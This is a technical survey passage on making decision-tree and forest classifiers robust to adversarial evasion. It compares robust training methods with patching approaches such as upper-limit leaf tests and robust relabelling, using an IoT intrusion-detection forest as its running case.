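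Suppose only malicious samples can move. Let $L_0$ and $L_1$ be the numbers of benign and malicious samples that are certain to go left, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ the numbers certain to go right. Another $I_1$ malicious samples are close enough to the threshold to go either way. The attacker does most damage by giving both sides the same mix of classes, which takes

$$x = \frac{L_0 (R_1 + I_1) - L_1 R_0}{L_0 + R_0}$$

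of the movable samples on the left, rounded to a whole number between 0 and $I_1$.

Here is a made-up case with four benign and four malicious samples. Split A separates them perfectly, but two malicious samples lie just to the right of its threshold. Split B, which uses another feature, leaves one malicious sample on the benign side, but no sample is near its threshold.

| | Impurity, no attack | Impurity, worst case | Correct, no attack | Correct, worst case |
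|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 0 | 0.33 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Split B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For split A, the formula gives $x = 4$, but only two samples can move, so both go left. An ordinary learner would choose A and GROOT would choose B.

Vos and Verwer compared single trees on 14 datasets, letting the attacker move every feature by up to 0.1. GROOT and TREANT both raised average adversarial accuracy by about 21 percentage points over ordinary trees, and GROOT trained about 100 times faster than TREANT. The four-case method was only about two points behind them and did much better than it had in TREANT's tests. The difference may be due to the attacker, which in TREANT's tests could make only specific changes, such as understating a bill, within a total budget. GROOT also lets the user specify that a feature can only increase, or that only malicious samples move, which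 roughly describes an attacker who floods a network.

### What retraining costs now

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, timed these methods on six datasets, cutting the larger ones to 10,000 samples. Each cell below gives accuracy, adversarial accuracy and training time for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | TREANT forest |
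|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.92 / 0.83 / 0.15 s | 0.94 / 0.92 / 0.53 s | 0.91 / 0.88 / 2,905 s |
| German credit | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.04 s | 0.70 / 0.69 / 0.57 s | 0.69 / 0.66 / 1,443 s |
| Malware prediction | 0.58 / 0.41 / 0.62 s | 0.59 / 0.58 / 3.20 s | did not finish |
| Fraud detection | 0.77 / 0.10 / 0.32 s | 0.77 / 0.76 / 2.51 s | did not finish |

The fraud result probably overstates GROOT's advantage over an ordinary forest. Gerlach and colleagues chose ε so that attacks would succeed on about a tenth of the inputs that a well-tuned ordinary forest gets right. Attacks succeeded far more often against the ordinary forest in the table, so it seems to have been unusually fragile.

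The times exclude the search for good settings, which requires training and verifying many candidate models. Verifying a GROOT forest took 10 to 100 times as long as training it, so most of the time in robust training now goes to verification, which a patched forest also needs.

### Cases near the line

Despite its name, adversarial pruning is a form of retraining, because it prunes the training data rather than the tree. If two samples with different labels are within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to the same point, so no model can classify both correctly under attack. The method deletes as few samples as possible to break up all such pairs. The learner then chooses every split afresh when it trains an ordinary model on the rest. As Vos and Verwer (2023) note in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, it can still put a threshold right beside a remaining sample.

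Their own method, robust relabelling, is a patch because it keeps the splits. They also tried retraining, using the method's score to grow new trees. For each candidate split, the learner counts the training samples that would withstand attack under the best possible labels, then picks the split with the highest count. Training on 2,000 samples this way took more than an hour. The trees were about as robust as relabelled GROOT trees, which took a small fraction of the time.

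*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a boosting method that removes splits from each tree after growing it, to make sure a bound on the loss under attack goes down. Removing a split has the same effect as giving every leaf below it the same label, so a defender could prune a finished model this way as a patch. But this method grows each later tree to improve on the pruned ones, so the pruning is part of training.

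Large-spread ensembles are the hardest to classify as patching or retraining. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) make a forest's robustness quick to verify by requiring thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than 2ε apart. An attacker who can move a feature by at most ε then cannot use it against two trees at once. Attacks on different trees therefore never conflict, and the verifier can examine the trees one at a time. If the trees vote, the attack succeeds exactly when the attacker can make more than half of them misclassify the input.

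To build such a forest, they first train an ordinary one with more trees than they need. They then select trees from it one at a time, choosing the tree that clashes on the fewest features and moving clashing thresholds apart by random amounts. This happens after ordinary training, but it changes the learned splits, so it is not a patch in the sense used here. Discarding trees without changing their splits would have been a patch, but they found that this could not work on their datasets because any two trees in an ordinary forest already clashed.

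Moving the thresholds affected accuracy very differently across datasets. With 101 trees and ε = 0.015, accuracy on handwritten 2s and 6s stayed at 99%, while robustness rose from about 67% to 94%. On a malware dataset, robustness rose from 78% to 88%, but accuracy fell from 98% to 88%. Verifying all the test digits took 129 seconds, whereas an existing tool spent 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest and left 190 images undecided.

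### Reasons to patch, and their limits

Speed is the most obvious reason to patch, but it is a weaker reason now that GROOT can train a forest on 10,000 samples in about three seconds than it was when the alternative was TREANT. Some patches are no faster than retraining. Robust relabelling, for example, takes seconds for a single tree but much longer for an ensemble of 100. Patching still saves time if the original training data are hard to obtain, or if every new model has to go through a long approval process.

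That approval process is a better reason to patch rather than retrain. An operator may have spent months testing a forest and setting its alarm thresholds. If a patch changes one leaf of a single tree, only inputs that reach that leaf can get a different answer, so the operator knows what to retest. In an ensemble, the changed leaf can affect every output configuration that includes it. A monitor like *AdIoTack*'s, which raises an alarm when too few trees agree, may also need new thresholds after a patch. The earlier validation still holds only for inputs that reach no changed leaf.

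People can also inspect a patch. A network engineer could easily read an added test that flags traffic above a recorded maximum and judge whether the limit is sensible. This works well for a small tree, but a forest of a hundred deep trees may need thousands of such changes, and few people will read them all. Even then, a program can list exactly what changed, which is harder after retraining has replaced every split.

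A patch needs no collection of known attacks, but most robust training doesn't need one either. Adversarial boosting generates its own attacks, and the four-case method, TREANT and GROOT need only a description of what the attacker can change. Robust relabelling needs the same description. A check based on benign maxima needs only benign records, although its designer still assumes that attacks push the counts upwards.

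The main argument against patching is that fixed splits limit what it can achieve. If the made-up tree above contains split A, no choice of labels gets more than six of the eight samples right under attack. Split B would allow seven, but a patch that only changes labels cannot introduce it. This limit seems to matter in practice, since Vos and Verwer found that relabelled forests did better on average if GROOT had chosen their splits. A patch that rejects suspicious inputs can avoid some of these errors, but it gives no answer for the inputs it rejects.

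### Does robust training cost benign accuracy?

Pashamokhtari et al. patched their IoT forest instead of retraining it, and they argue that robust training sacrifices benign accuracy. This is not true in general, though the loss can be large.

Kantchelian and his co-authors reported no loss from adversarial boosting, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The error rates of 0.20% and 0.25% amount to four and five mistakes on 1,990 test images. The hardened model also needed deeper trees, with up to six tests on a path instead of four, and all the models were tuned on the test images themselves. The result rules out little more than a large loss on this easy task. A 2026 retraining experiment found a small loss of about 0.001.

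The results from Gerlach and colleagues are more useful because they cover several kinds of data. GROOT forests were at least as accurate as ordinary ones on five of the six datasets, and lost three percentage points on German credit. But the radii were small, and a larger radius can reduce accuracy more. In the four-case method's tests, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0% on cod-rna, a dataset with eight features, and from 76.0% to 70.9% on the physics dataset HIGGS. The gain in robustness on cod-rna was modest, as the average smallest change needed to evade the model rose from 0.034 to 0.054. Chen and colleagues had trained that model for ε = 0.2, far more than it could withstand, so a smaller training radius might have reduced accuracy less.

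An operator can also choose how much accuracy to risk by setting GROOT's ρ, the share of movable samples that the attacker is assumed to move. It ranges from 0, which ignores the attacker, to 1, which assumes that all of them move. None of these tests used a device classifier like *AdIoTack*'s, so they do not show how much robust training would reduce accuracy there. GROOT's training time grows only slightly faster than the number of samples, so trying it on that forest's 668,415 minutes of traffic would probably take hours at most.

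## Adding upper limits to leaves

The forest that monitors IoT devices misses disguised floods because many of its leaves have no upper limit on the counts that a flood raises. Pashamokhtari and colleagues add the missing limits to the trained trees, taking each limit from the benign training data.

### Finding the missing limits

A feature is bounded at a leaf if at least one test on the path to it requires the feature to be at or below a threshold. Otherwise the feature is unbounded, and an attacker can raise it indefinitely without leaving the leaf's region. This happens if the path never tests the feature or takes the "greater than" branch at every test of it.

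The researchers explain this with a tree that has three features and four leaves, one for each of four classes of device:

```
f1 ≤ 100?
├─ yes → f2 ≤ 50?
│         ├─ yes → A
│         └─ no  → B
└─ no  → f3 ≤ 70?
          ├─ yes → C
          └─ no  → D
```

To reach leaf C, an input needs f1 above 100 and f3 at or below 70. Its f1 could be 101 or a billion, and its f2 could be anything. Here is the same check for all four leaves:

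| Leaf | Bounded | Unbounded, though the path tests it | Unbounded, and the path never tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | f1, f2 | none | f3 |
| B | f1 | f2 | f3 |
| C | f3 | f1 | f2 |
| D | none | f1, f3 | f2 |

Leaf D has no upper limits, so a flood that raises all three counts to absurdly high values gets the label D, as if it were ordinary traffic from that device.

An upper-limit patch is one more test just before the leaf:

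$$f \le \max(l_f).$$

Here $l$ is the leaf, $f$ is the feature, and $\max(l_f)$ is the largest value of that feature in the benign training data. An input that passes gets the leaf's usual label, and an input that fails goes to a new leaf labeled "malicious".

Pashamokhtari and colleagues add these tests in two steps. Essential patches cover features that the path tests without limiting them. In the example, B needs a patch on f2, C needs one on f1, and D needs patches on f1 and f3. With made-up maxima, the patched tree looks like this:

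```
f1 ≤ 100?
├─ yes → f2 ≤ 50?
│         ├─ yes → A
│         └─ no  → f2 ≤ 80?
│                   ├─ yes → B
│                   └─ no  → malicious
└─ no  → f3 ≤ 70?
          ├─ yes → f1 ≤ 240?
          │         ├─ yes → C
          │         └─ no  → malicious
          └─ no  → f1 ≤ 300 and f3 ≤ 90?
                    ├─ yes → D
                    └─ no  → malicious
```

A benign input with f1 = 180, f2 = 20 and f3 = 60 belongs to C. If a flood raises f1 to 5,000, the original tree still classifies the input as C, while the patched tree classifies it as malicious. If the flood raises f2 to 5,000 instead, both trees classify the input as C, because that path has no condition on f2.

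Additional patches close this gap. The operator chooses a feature and puts an upper limit on it at every leaf, whether or not the path to that leaf tests the feature. Choosing f3 gives leaves A and B the limit they lacked. A patch can also tighten an existing limit. Leaf C accepts f3 up to 70, but if the largest benign value of f3 at that leaf was 55, the new limit is 55.

The example tree has eight combinations of leaf and unbounded feature. Essential patches close four, an additional patch on f3 closes two more, and an additional patch on f2 closes the last two.

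An operator could patch every leaf for every feature, but Pashamokhtari and colleagues warn that this makes the model complex and slow. The concern about speed seems overstated for their monitor. Each input reaches only one leaf per tree, so 16 features add at most 16 tests per tree, or 1,600 in a forest of 100 trees. The monitor has to produce a result only once a minute.

Complexity is a fairer concern, since a tree ten tests deep can have 1,024 leaves, and 100 such trees could need about 1.6 million limits. Pashamokhtari's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference*, which restates the method, reports that adding them is still quick. The time grows in proportion to the number of trees, nodes and features, and the operator adds the limits once, offline.

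### One maximum per leaf or one per device

The formula, read literally, sets a separate maximum for each leaf, but the researchers' example sets one for a whole device. In their training data, an Amazon Echo never sent more than four DNS packets (requests to look up an internet address) in a minute, so the Echo's limit is 4. The four-leaf tree fits both readings, because each class in it has only one leaf.

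A real forest has many leaves for the Echo. Suppose one of them received only minutes with at most one DNS packet during training. If each leaf had its own limit, a benign minute with three DNS packets would fail the test at that leaf, although three is normal for an Echo. The same minute would pass with a limit per device, because every Echo leaf would then allow four.

If a leaf's maximum is computed only from training minutes of the device the leaf predicts, it cannot exceed that device's overall maximum. Limits per leaf therefore give an attacker a narrower range of values to use. But many leaves hold few training examples, so their maxima depend partly on chance, and new benign traffic is more likely to exceed them. Limits per device are more stable and far fewer, since nine devices and 16 features give 144 limits, which a network engineer could check in an afternoon.

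The researchers probably used limits per device. They say patching should not affect benign traffic if the training data capture the maximum volume "for each class". The choice of limits affects how the patched forest behaves as an attack grows and how far their claim about benign traffic holds.

### Why benign outputs stay the same

Let $h_t(x)$ be the answer of tree $t$ to input $x$, and let $\ell_t(x)$ be the leaf that $x$ reaches in that tree. Write $P_\ell$ for the set of features with a patch at leaf $\ell$, and $M_{\ell,f}$ for the limit on feature $f$ there. The patched tree's answer is

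$$
h'_t(x) =
\begin{cases}
h_t(x) & \text{if } x_f \le M_{\ell_t(x),f} \text{ for every } f \in P_{\ell_t(x)}, \\
\text{malicious} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

All the new tests come after the original ones, so $x$ still follows its original path to $\ell_t(x)$. If $x$ is within every limit there, the tree's vote doesn't change. If this holds in every tree, the predicted device and the score stay the same. The alarm also stays the same if the operator keeps the old alarm thresholds.

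The proof assumes that a benign input stays within the limits at every leaf it reaches. When each leaf has its own limits, the training data meet this condition as long as each maximum is computed from all the training minutes that reach the leaf. In a random forest, each tree grows on a resample that leaves out about a third of the data, so maxima from the resample alone might be too low for the omitted minutes.

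Per-device limits can change some votes on benign traffic to "malicious", a problem the researchers do not discuss. Suppose a minute of benign traffic from an Echo gets 90 votes for "Echo" and ten for "LiFX bulb". The ten trees that mistake it for a bulb compare it with the bulb's limits, which an Echo can exceed while staying within its own.

This does no harm when the forest identified the right device. The ten votes were never for "Echo", so the Echo keeps its 90. The lowest alarm threshold in this forest is 0.57, so a benign minute that raised no alarm had more than half its votes go to one device. If that was the correct device, the "malicious" votes cannot outnumber the correct ones, and the minute still passes.

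The result can change if the forest identified the wrong device. Suppose 70 trees mistake an Echo for a Belkin switch, whose threshold is 0.68. The original monitor raises no alarm, but the patched one does if the Echo's traffic exceeds the switch's limits, which adds a false positive. The researchers claim that accuracy and false positives stay exactly the same if the training data capture each device's maximum. With limits per device, that is true only for minutes that the forest already identified correctly.

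### From one tree to a vote

A patch changes one tree's vote, but the monitor raises an alarm only if too few trees agree. For example, a disguised attack might get 95 of 100 votes for the victim's device, a score of 0.95, when the alarm threshold is 0.7. If the attack exceeds a limit in 20 of the trees, at most 20 votes change to "malicious". At least 75 votes for the device remain, so the score is at least 0.75 and the attack passes.

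The patches would have to change 26 votes to bring the score below 0.7, but the number depends on the device's threshold. The Echo's actual threshold of 0.84 would require 12 changed votes, and the LiFX bulb's 0.57 would require 39.

Essential patches may not protect a forest even if they work in individual trees, because each tree tests different features on different paths. For example, a count that the attacker inflates may be limited in 20 trees but not in the other 80, because the paths in those trees never test it.

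An additional patch has a much stronger effect because it limits the same feature at every leaf of every tree. If each device has one maximum, a count above it removes all the votes for the device at once, and the score drops from 0.95 to zero. If each leaf has its own maximum, the votes drop out gradually as the count grows, since some leaves have lower limits than others.

An operator who uses one maximum per device could get the same alarms without changing the trees, by checking the chosen count afterwards against the maximum for the device the original forest predicts. The alarms are the same here because every alarm threshold is above one half. With limits in the leaves, a count above the maximum removes all the predicted device's votes, and no other device can have enough to avoid an alarm. If the count is within the limit, the predicted device keeps all its votes, and the alarm depends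 on its score as before.

That makes the additional patch look much like an ordinary rate limit. An operator who already knows that an address belongs to an Echo could simply raise an alarm whenever its traffic exceeds the Echo's maximum. The forest may still add some protection, because it can detect an odd combination of counts that are each within their limits. Pashamokhtari and colleagues don't compare the patched forest with a plain set of rate limits, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from the trees.

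### Replaying attacks that worked before

The researchers tested the patches against two kinds of reflection attack. In a SYN attack, the device answers forged requests to open a connection. In an SSDP attack, it answers through a protocol that devices use to find each other on a local network. The attacks ranged from 100 to 1,000 packets a minute. Before patching, a search found disguises for each kind of attack on seven of the nine devices.

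They grouped the results by attack impact: low (under 200 packets a minute), medium (200 to 700) and high (above 700). The additional patch covered one feature, the number of packets that a device sends to the internet. The detection rates were:

| Attack and patches | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDP, essential only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SYN, essential only | below 63% | below 75% | 86% |
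| SYN, essential and additional | 63% | 75% | 100% |

Essential patches were enough for SSDP attacks, which suggests that the relevant paths in most trees already tested the SSDP counts and only lacked an upper limit. SYN attacks affect the device's general internet traffic. Some large SYN attacks still evaded detection after the essential patches, so some paths must not have tested the packet count. The additional patch caught these attacks.

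The patched model's headline detection rate for disguised attacks is 92%, but the researchers don't explain how they averaged the results. A simple average of the three SSDP rates and the three SYN rates with both patches is about 90%, so their calculation must give more weight to SSDP attacks or to larger attacks. The breakdown is more useful to an operator because an overall rate depends on which attacks the testers include and in what proportions.

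The SYN attacks that still passed had an average impact of 117 packets a minute. The largest was 636, on a Chromecast streaming device. Since the Chromecast's replies count as outgoing packets, at least one benign minute in the training data must have had 636 or more. A tighter limit would flag that minute in at least some trees.

Attack packets also add to the device's own traffic. If a Chromecast's limit were 700 packets and it was already sending 500, an attacker could add only 200 without exceeding it. The limit is therefore the most an attacker could send, and the attacker may have room for far fewer packets in a typical minute.

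### Searching the patched forest again

All the attacks in that test came from a search of the unpatched forest, so none of them was adaptive.

Pashamokhtari and colleagues did run their search again, for SYN attacks. The patched forest had fewer evasions than the original at every impact above 200 packets, and the search found none above 600. One replayed attack did get through with 636 packets, so the search probably ran only at round values, such as 600 and 700. They report no such search for SSDP attacks in the journal version, so the perfect score there rests on old attacks alone. (An earlier preprint by Pashamokhtari and colleagues describes the same search as one for SSDP attacks, but the thesis agrees with the journal version.)

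The search is also greedy. It goes through the trees one at a time and, in each, takes the first suitable leaf that fits its earlier choices. It skips a tree if no leaf fits, and it never revises a choice. The outcome depends on the order of the trees, so the researchers repeat the search with the trees shuffled, but it can still miss evasions.

The search appears to miss some evasions. Pashamokhtari observes that the number of evasions starts to rise at an impact of 400 packets. But the search looks for attacks of at least a given size, so any combination of leaves that allows 1,000 packets also allows 400. If the search were exhaustive, the number of evasions could only stay level or fall as the required impact grows.

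Failing to find an evasion above 600 packets does not prove that none exists. The additional patch gives a firmer guarantee because a SYN attack has to raise the number of outgoing packets, and no tree can vote for the device once that number exceeds the device's recorded maximum. The operator can confirm this from the limits without any search.

Below the maximum, an operator would need an exact method, such as Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program. Such a method could also show whether essential patches alone would withstand an adaptive attacker, which the published tests do not establish.

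### What the test says about benign traffic

After essential patching, the forest had an accuracy of 96% and a false-positive rate of 0.09% on the test data. The researchers report that both figures were identical to those before patching. The test data came from the six weeks after the training period, so the test is a fair check that the limits did not immediately go out of date.

The false-positive rate is doubtful, though, because an earlier table in the same paper gives 9% for the original forest. Most likely, somebody wrote 9% as the fraction 0.09 and then added a percent sign. Pashamokhtari repeats both figures in the thesis without resolving the conflict.

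A device produces 1,440 one-minute readings a day, so a rate of 9% would mean about 130 false alarms per device per day, and 0.09% would mean about one. The 9% rate seems more plausible, because the alarm threshold is only one standard deviation below the mean score, and a fair number of benign minutes would normally score below that.

Individual results may have changed even though the rates did not. Some trees may have switched to "malicious" on benign minutes without pushing any score below its threshold. Rounding could also hide small changes. If the true rate is 9% and is reported to the nearest percent, several hundred extra false alarms among the 285,969 test minutes would not change the reported rate.

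A bigger gap is that neither the paper nor the thesis reports results on benign traffic after additional patching. The evidence that patching doesn't reduce benign accuracy comes from a forest with only essential patches, while the best SYN detection rates come from a forest that also limits outgoing packets. Quoting these results together would misleadingly suggest that one model was shown to achieve both. The extra limit is also the patch most likely to cause false alarms, because a minute of benign traffic that exceeds it can lose all its benign votes at once.

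### Deeper trees leave fewer gaps

Pashamokhtari and colleagues also studied how the size of an unpatched forest affects the number of evasions. Increasing the number of trees from 50 to 300, each ten tests deep, made almost no difference. Depth mattered much more. With 100 trees, the search found this many SSDP evasions:

| Maximum depth | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
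| Evasions found | 37 | 33 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The pattern was similar for SYN attacks. A longer path has more tests, so its leaf region is smaller and is likely to have upper limits on more features. It is also harder to find one input that fits the regions in many trees at once. The researchers suggest that extra trees help less because each is grown on a different resample, so its tests are less likely to conflict with those in the other trees.

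The operator sets tree depth before training, so changing it can't repair a forest already in service. The zero at depth 20 also comes from the greedy search, which may fail more often when suitable combinations are rare. The researchers give no benign accuracy for the deeper forests. Deeper trees can fit quirks of the training data, and if the trees then agree less on new benign traffic, the monitor would raise more false alarms.

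### Range limits in later work

*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) describes the closest later idea, a tree-based classifier called FERL-deep. Like AdIoTack's patches, FERL-deep uses the training data to add limits to a finished tree. Each node records the range of its feature among the training examples that reached it, and the classifier gives less weight to an input outside that range. The paper does not test AdIoTack's patches.

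Unlike AdIoTack's limits, these apply at both ends of the range and take effect gradually. If the training values at a node ran from 2 to 6, a range of 4, inputs between 2 and 6 have full weight, and the weight fades to zero at −2 and 10. A benign value slightly above the training maximum therefore loses a little weight instead of triggering a "malicious" vote.

The limits apply only at prediction time, so the researchers could test the same tree with and without them. Across 30 datasets, average accuracy was 82.00% without the limits and 81.99% with them. On seven datasets, the researchers also tested whether out-of-range inputs could be distinguished from ordinary ones by how strongly the model's rules applied to each input. With the limits, the ROC AUC rose from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 99%.

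This is encouraging for limits that depend on a position in the tree, which might seem too tight for new benign data. But the wide margin probably helps, and AdIoTack's limits have no margin. The out-of-range inputs also did not come from an attacker searching for a way past the limits. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* notes that the method cannot be expected to detect a new class of input whose features stay within the usual ranges.

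### Attacks within the limits

An attack that keeps a device within its normal volume can also get past upper-limit patches, as Pashamokhtari and colleagues acknowledge. The limits cap how much each device can contribute to a flood, but not how many devices take part, so an average of 117 packets a minute, which is trivial from one light bulb, could be a nuisance from a hundred thousand.

Limits are also less useful when a device's behavior is less predictable. If a laptop backed up its whole disk once during the training period, its maximum would be so high that almost any flood would fall below it. Among IoT devices, the Chromecast has a milder form of this problem.

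Upper limits are even less effective against an attacker who makes small changes in any direction. In the four-leaf tree, an input with f1 = 90 and f2 = 51 belongs to B, but lowering f2 by one moves it to A. Neither value is near a benign maximum, so no upper limit would prevent this.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* addresses these smaller changes without retraining the forest. Their system, Iceman, starts with labelled benign and attack records and an assumed limit on what the attacker can change. It uses a verification tool to find boxes of inputs near these records that the forest would misclassify, then flags any new input that falls in or close to one of the boxes. Its detection performance was at least 98% in four case studies, and it was 5 to 115 times faster than the previous best evasion detector.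 Unlike upper-limit patches, Iceman needs examples of attacks, so its boxes cover variations on attacks the defender already knows.

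## Changing the labels of leaves

An upper limit rarely stops an attacker who can only change features slightly. In the four-leaf tree of the previous section, lowering one count from 51 to 50 changed the prediction from B to A. The change would not have affected the prediction if both leaves had had the same label. Robust relabelling, a patch that Vos and Verwer presented in 2022, keeps all the splits of a trained tree and changes its leaf labels so that as many training samples as possible are still classified correctly under attack.

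### Samples that compete for a leaf

The method is for two classes, 0 and 1. Let $S(i)$ be the set of inputs the attacker can turn sample $i$ into, and let $R(i)$ be the set of leaves the sample can reach, which are those whose regions overlap $S(i)$. Sample $i$ is safe if and only if every leaf in $R(i)$ has the sample's own class as its label, because the attacker can move the sample into any of these leaves.

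If two samples of different classes can reach the same leaf, at most one of them can be safe, because the leaf has only one label. Vos and Verwer treat these conflicts as a problem about graphs, which needs a few terms:

- The conflict graph has one vertex for each training sample, and an edge between any two samples of different classes that can reach a common leaf.
- A graph is bipartite if its vertices fall into two groups and every edge runs from one group to the other. The conflict graph is bipartite because every edge joins a 0 to a 1.
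- A matching is a set of edges that have no vertices in common.
- A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge.

Removing a vertex cover removes every conflict, so the smallest cover is the smallest set of samples the defender has to give up. No known method finds it quickly for every graph. Bipartite graphs are easier because, by Kőnig's theorem, the smallest vertex cover has as many vertices as the largest matching has edges. Fast algorithms find the largest matching, and a simple procedure converts it into a cover of the same size.

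Robust relabelling therefore works like this:

1. Find the leaves that each training sample can reach.
2. Draw an edge between every two samples of different classes that share a reachable leaf.
3. Compute a maximum matching.
4. Convert the matching into a minimum vertex cover, and set the covered samples aside.
5. Give each leaf the class of the remaining samples that can reach it.

The conversion starts at every class-0 vertex that has no edge in the matching. It follows edges outside the matching to class-1 vertices and edges inside the matching back to class-0 vertices, marking every vertex it visits. The cover consists of the unmarked class-0 vertices and the marked class-1 vertices.

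### A worked example

Take a tree with one feature and three leaves, and an attacker with ε = 0.05:

```
x ≤ 0.50?
├─ yes → 0                  (left leaf)
└─ no  → x ≤ 0.54?
          ├─ yes → 1        (middle leaf)
          └─ no  → 0        (right leaf)
```

There are four training samples:

| Sample | Class | Range under attack | Reachable leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0 | 0.42 to 0.52 | left, middle |
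| 0.48 | 0 | 0.43 to 0.53 | left, middle |
| 0.52 | 1 | 0.47 to 0.57 | left, middle, right |
| 0.57 | 0 | 0.52 to 0.62 | middle, right |

The tree classifies all four samples correctly when there is no attack, so its benign accuracy is 4/4. Its adversarial accuracy is 0/4 because an attacker can move each class-0 sample into the middle leaf and the class-1 sample into either of the other two leaves.

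The conflict graph has three edges, one from the sample at 0.52 to each class-0 sample. All three share the vertex 0.52, so a matching can contain only one of them, say the edge to 0.47. The samples at 0.48 and 0.57 are then unmatched. A walk from 0.48 goes to 0.52 and then along the matched edge to 0.47, so the walks from the unmatched samples mark every vertex. No class-0 vertex is unmarked, and the only marked class-1 vertex is 0.52, so the cover contains only the sample at 0.52.

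With 0.52 set aside, only class-0 samples remain, which together can reach all three leaves. The middle leaf's label changes from 1 to 0. Adversarial accuracy rises from 0/4 to 3/4, while benign accuracy falls from 4/4 to 3/4.

No sample in the middle leaf can be safe unless a neighbouring leaf has the same label, because the leaf is only 0.04 wide and a sample's range is 0.10 wide. The relabelled tree is also of little use as a classifier, since it predicts 0 for every input. The same thing happens on some real datasets.

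### Why no other labelling does better

Suppose $C$ is a minimum vertex cover of the conflict graph and there are $n$ training samples. The proof that relabelling is optimal has two parts.

No labelling can make more than $n - |C|$ samples safe. Two samples in conflict cannot both be safe under any labelling, so every edge has at least one unsafe end. The unsafe samples therefore form a vertex cover, which must contain at least $|C|$ samples.

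The method achieves this number. Removing $C$ leaves no edges, so remaining samples of different classes cannot reach the same leaf. The method can then give each leaf the class of the remaining samples that can reach it, which makes all $n - |C|$ remaining samples safe.

If no remaining sample can reach a leaf, its label does not affect the proof. The published algorithm labels such a leaf 1, but a defender who wants to change the tree as little as possible could keep the old label.

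The labelling step in the published pseudocode does not match the proof, so anyone implementing it as printed may get the wrong labels. It labels a leaf 0 if any class-0 sample can reach it, including samples in the cover, but the proof requires the covered samples to be removed first. If the classes in the example were swapped, the printed rule would label all three leaves 0 because the single class-0 sample can reach them, and only 1/4 would be safe instead of 3/4.

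There may be more than one smallest cover. If one benign and one malicious sample conflict, the cover can contain either, but giving up the benign sample risks a false alarm, while giving up the malicious one risks a missed attack. Vos and Verwer count all samples equally. An operator who cares more about missed attacks could give malicious samples more weight and look for the cover with the lowest total weight, which standard maximum-flow algorithms can find in a bipartite graph.

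### Running time

A tree with 31 leaves has about two billion possible labellings, and each extra leaf doubles the number. Robust relabelling avoids trying them all. For $n$ samples, $m$ features and $\ell$ leaves, its worst-case running time is

$$O(nm\ell + n^2\ell + n^{2.5}).$$

The terms are for finding the reachable leaves, comparing pairs of samples, and computing the matching with the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm.

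Ensembles take longer to relabel than single trees because they have far more leaves. For a wine dataset, Vos (2025) reports 31 leaves for the single tree, 2,807 for the boosted ensemble and 86,474 for the random forest in his doctoral dissertation, *Decision Tree Learning*. Comparing pairs of samples could be a bigger obstacle with large datasets. The 668,415 minutes of traffic behind the *AdIoTack* forest would form more than 200 billion pairs.

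Finding the best splits as well as the best labels is far harder. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, used general-purpose solvers to find both at once, but for most datasets they could prove optimality only for trees up to a depth of two.

### The price of keeping the splits

Adversarial pruning is based on the fact that no model can make two samples of different classes both safe if they are within 2ε of each other on every feature. Vos and Verwer credit Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri with first publishing this observation, in 2018.

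The same graph method gives the maximum number of samples that any model can make safe. The graph has an edge between every two samples of different classes within 2ε of each other, and $C_{\text{any}}$ is its minimum vertex cover. No model can make more than $n - |C_{\text{any}}|$ of the $n$ samples safe, and a model with freely chosen regions can achieve this.

A tree with fixed splits has all of these conflicts and possibly more. If an attacker can move two samples to the same point, that point lies in some leaf, and both samples can reach it. But two samples can also reach the same leaf at points far apart. The extra conflicts give the price of keeping the splits:

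$$\text{price} = |C_{\text{tree}}| - |C_{\text{any}}|.$$

In the worked example there is no such loss. The class-1 sample at 0.52 is within 0.10 of all three class-0 samples, so no model could do better than 3/4.

Suppose the same tree had only two training samples, a 0 at 0.40 and a 1 at 0.52. They are 0.12 apart, and a new tree with a single split at 0.46 would make both safe. In the existing tree, however, both can reach the left leaf, the 1 by moving down to 0.47, so relabelling can make only one of them safe.

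Vos and Verwer calculated the highest accuracy any model could reach under attack on several datasets as ε increased. At ε = 0.1, this limit was still 100% on a dataset about printing faults, but on another about blood donors, no model could beat always predicting the majority class. They recommend choosing ε between these extremes, since comparing methods is uninformative if the attacker can do nothing or everything. In some of their tests, the best possible trees of depth one or two already reached the limit. Small trees can therefore be as robust as any other model if their splits are in the right places, but a defender who patches a trained tree has to keep its existing splits.

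### More than two classes

Three samples from three different classes may all conflict with one another, so their conflict graph is a triangle. Its largest matching has one edge, but its smallest vertex cover has two vertices, so the equality in Kőnig's theorem no longer holds.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* when designing adversarial pruning, which deletes conflicting samples before training. With three or more classes, finding the smallest set to delete is NP-hard, though a greedy method finds one at most twice that size. The guarantee for robust relabelling likewise covers only two classes, so it does not apply to *AdIoTack*'s forest, which has nine devices to classify.

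The limit for any model extends to several classes, at least if the model may answer at random. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, let $q_v$ be the probability that the model classifies sample $v$ correctly under the worst attack. If an attacker can move several samples of different classes to one point, their values of $q$ add up to at most 1, because the model's probabilities at that point add up to 1. Maximising the average $q$ under these constraints is a linear program, which solvers handle well unless the number of constraints is too large.

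If three equally likely samples can all reach the same point, the model's best average accuracy is one third. If each pair can reach a shared point but all three cannot, the model can be right half the time on each sample.

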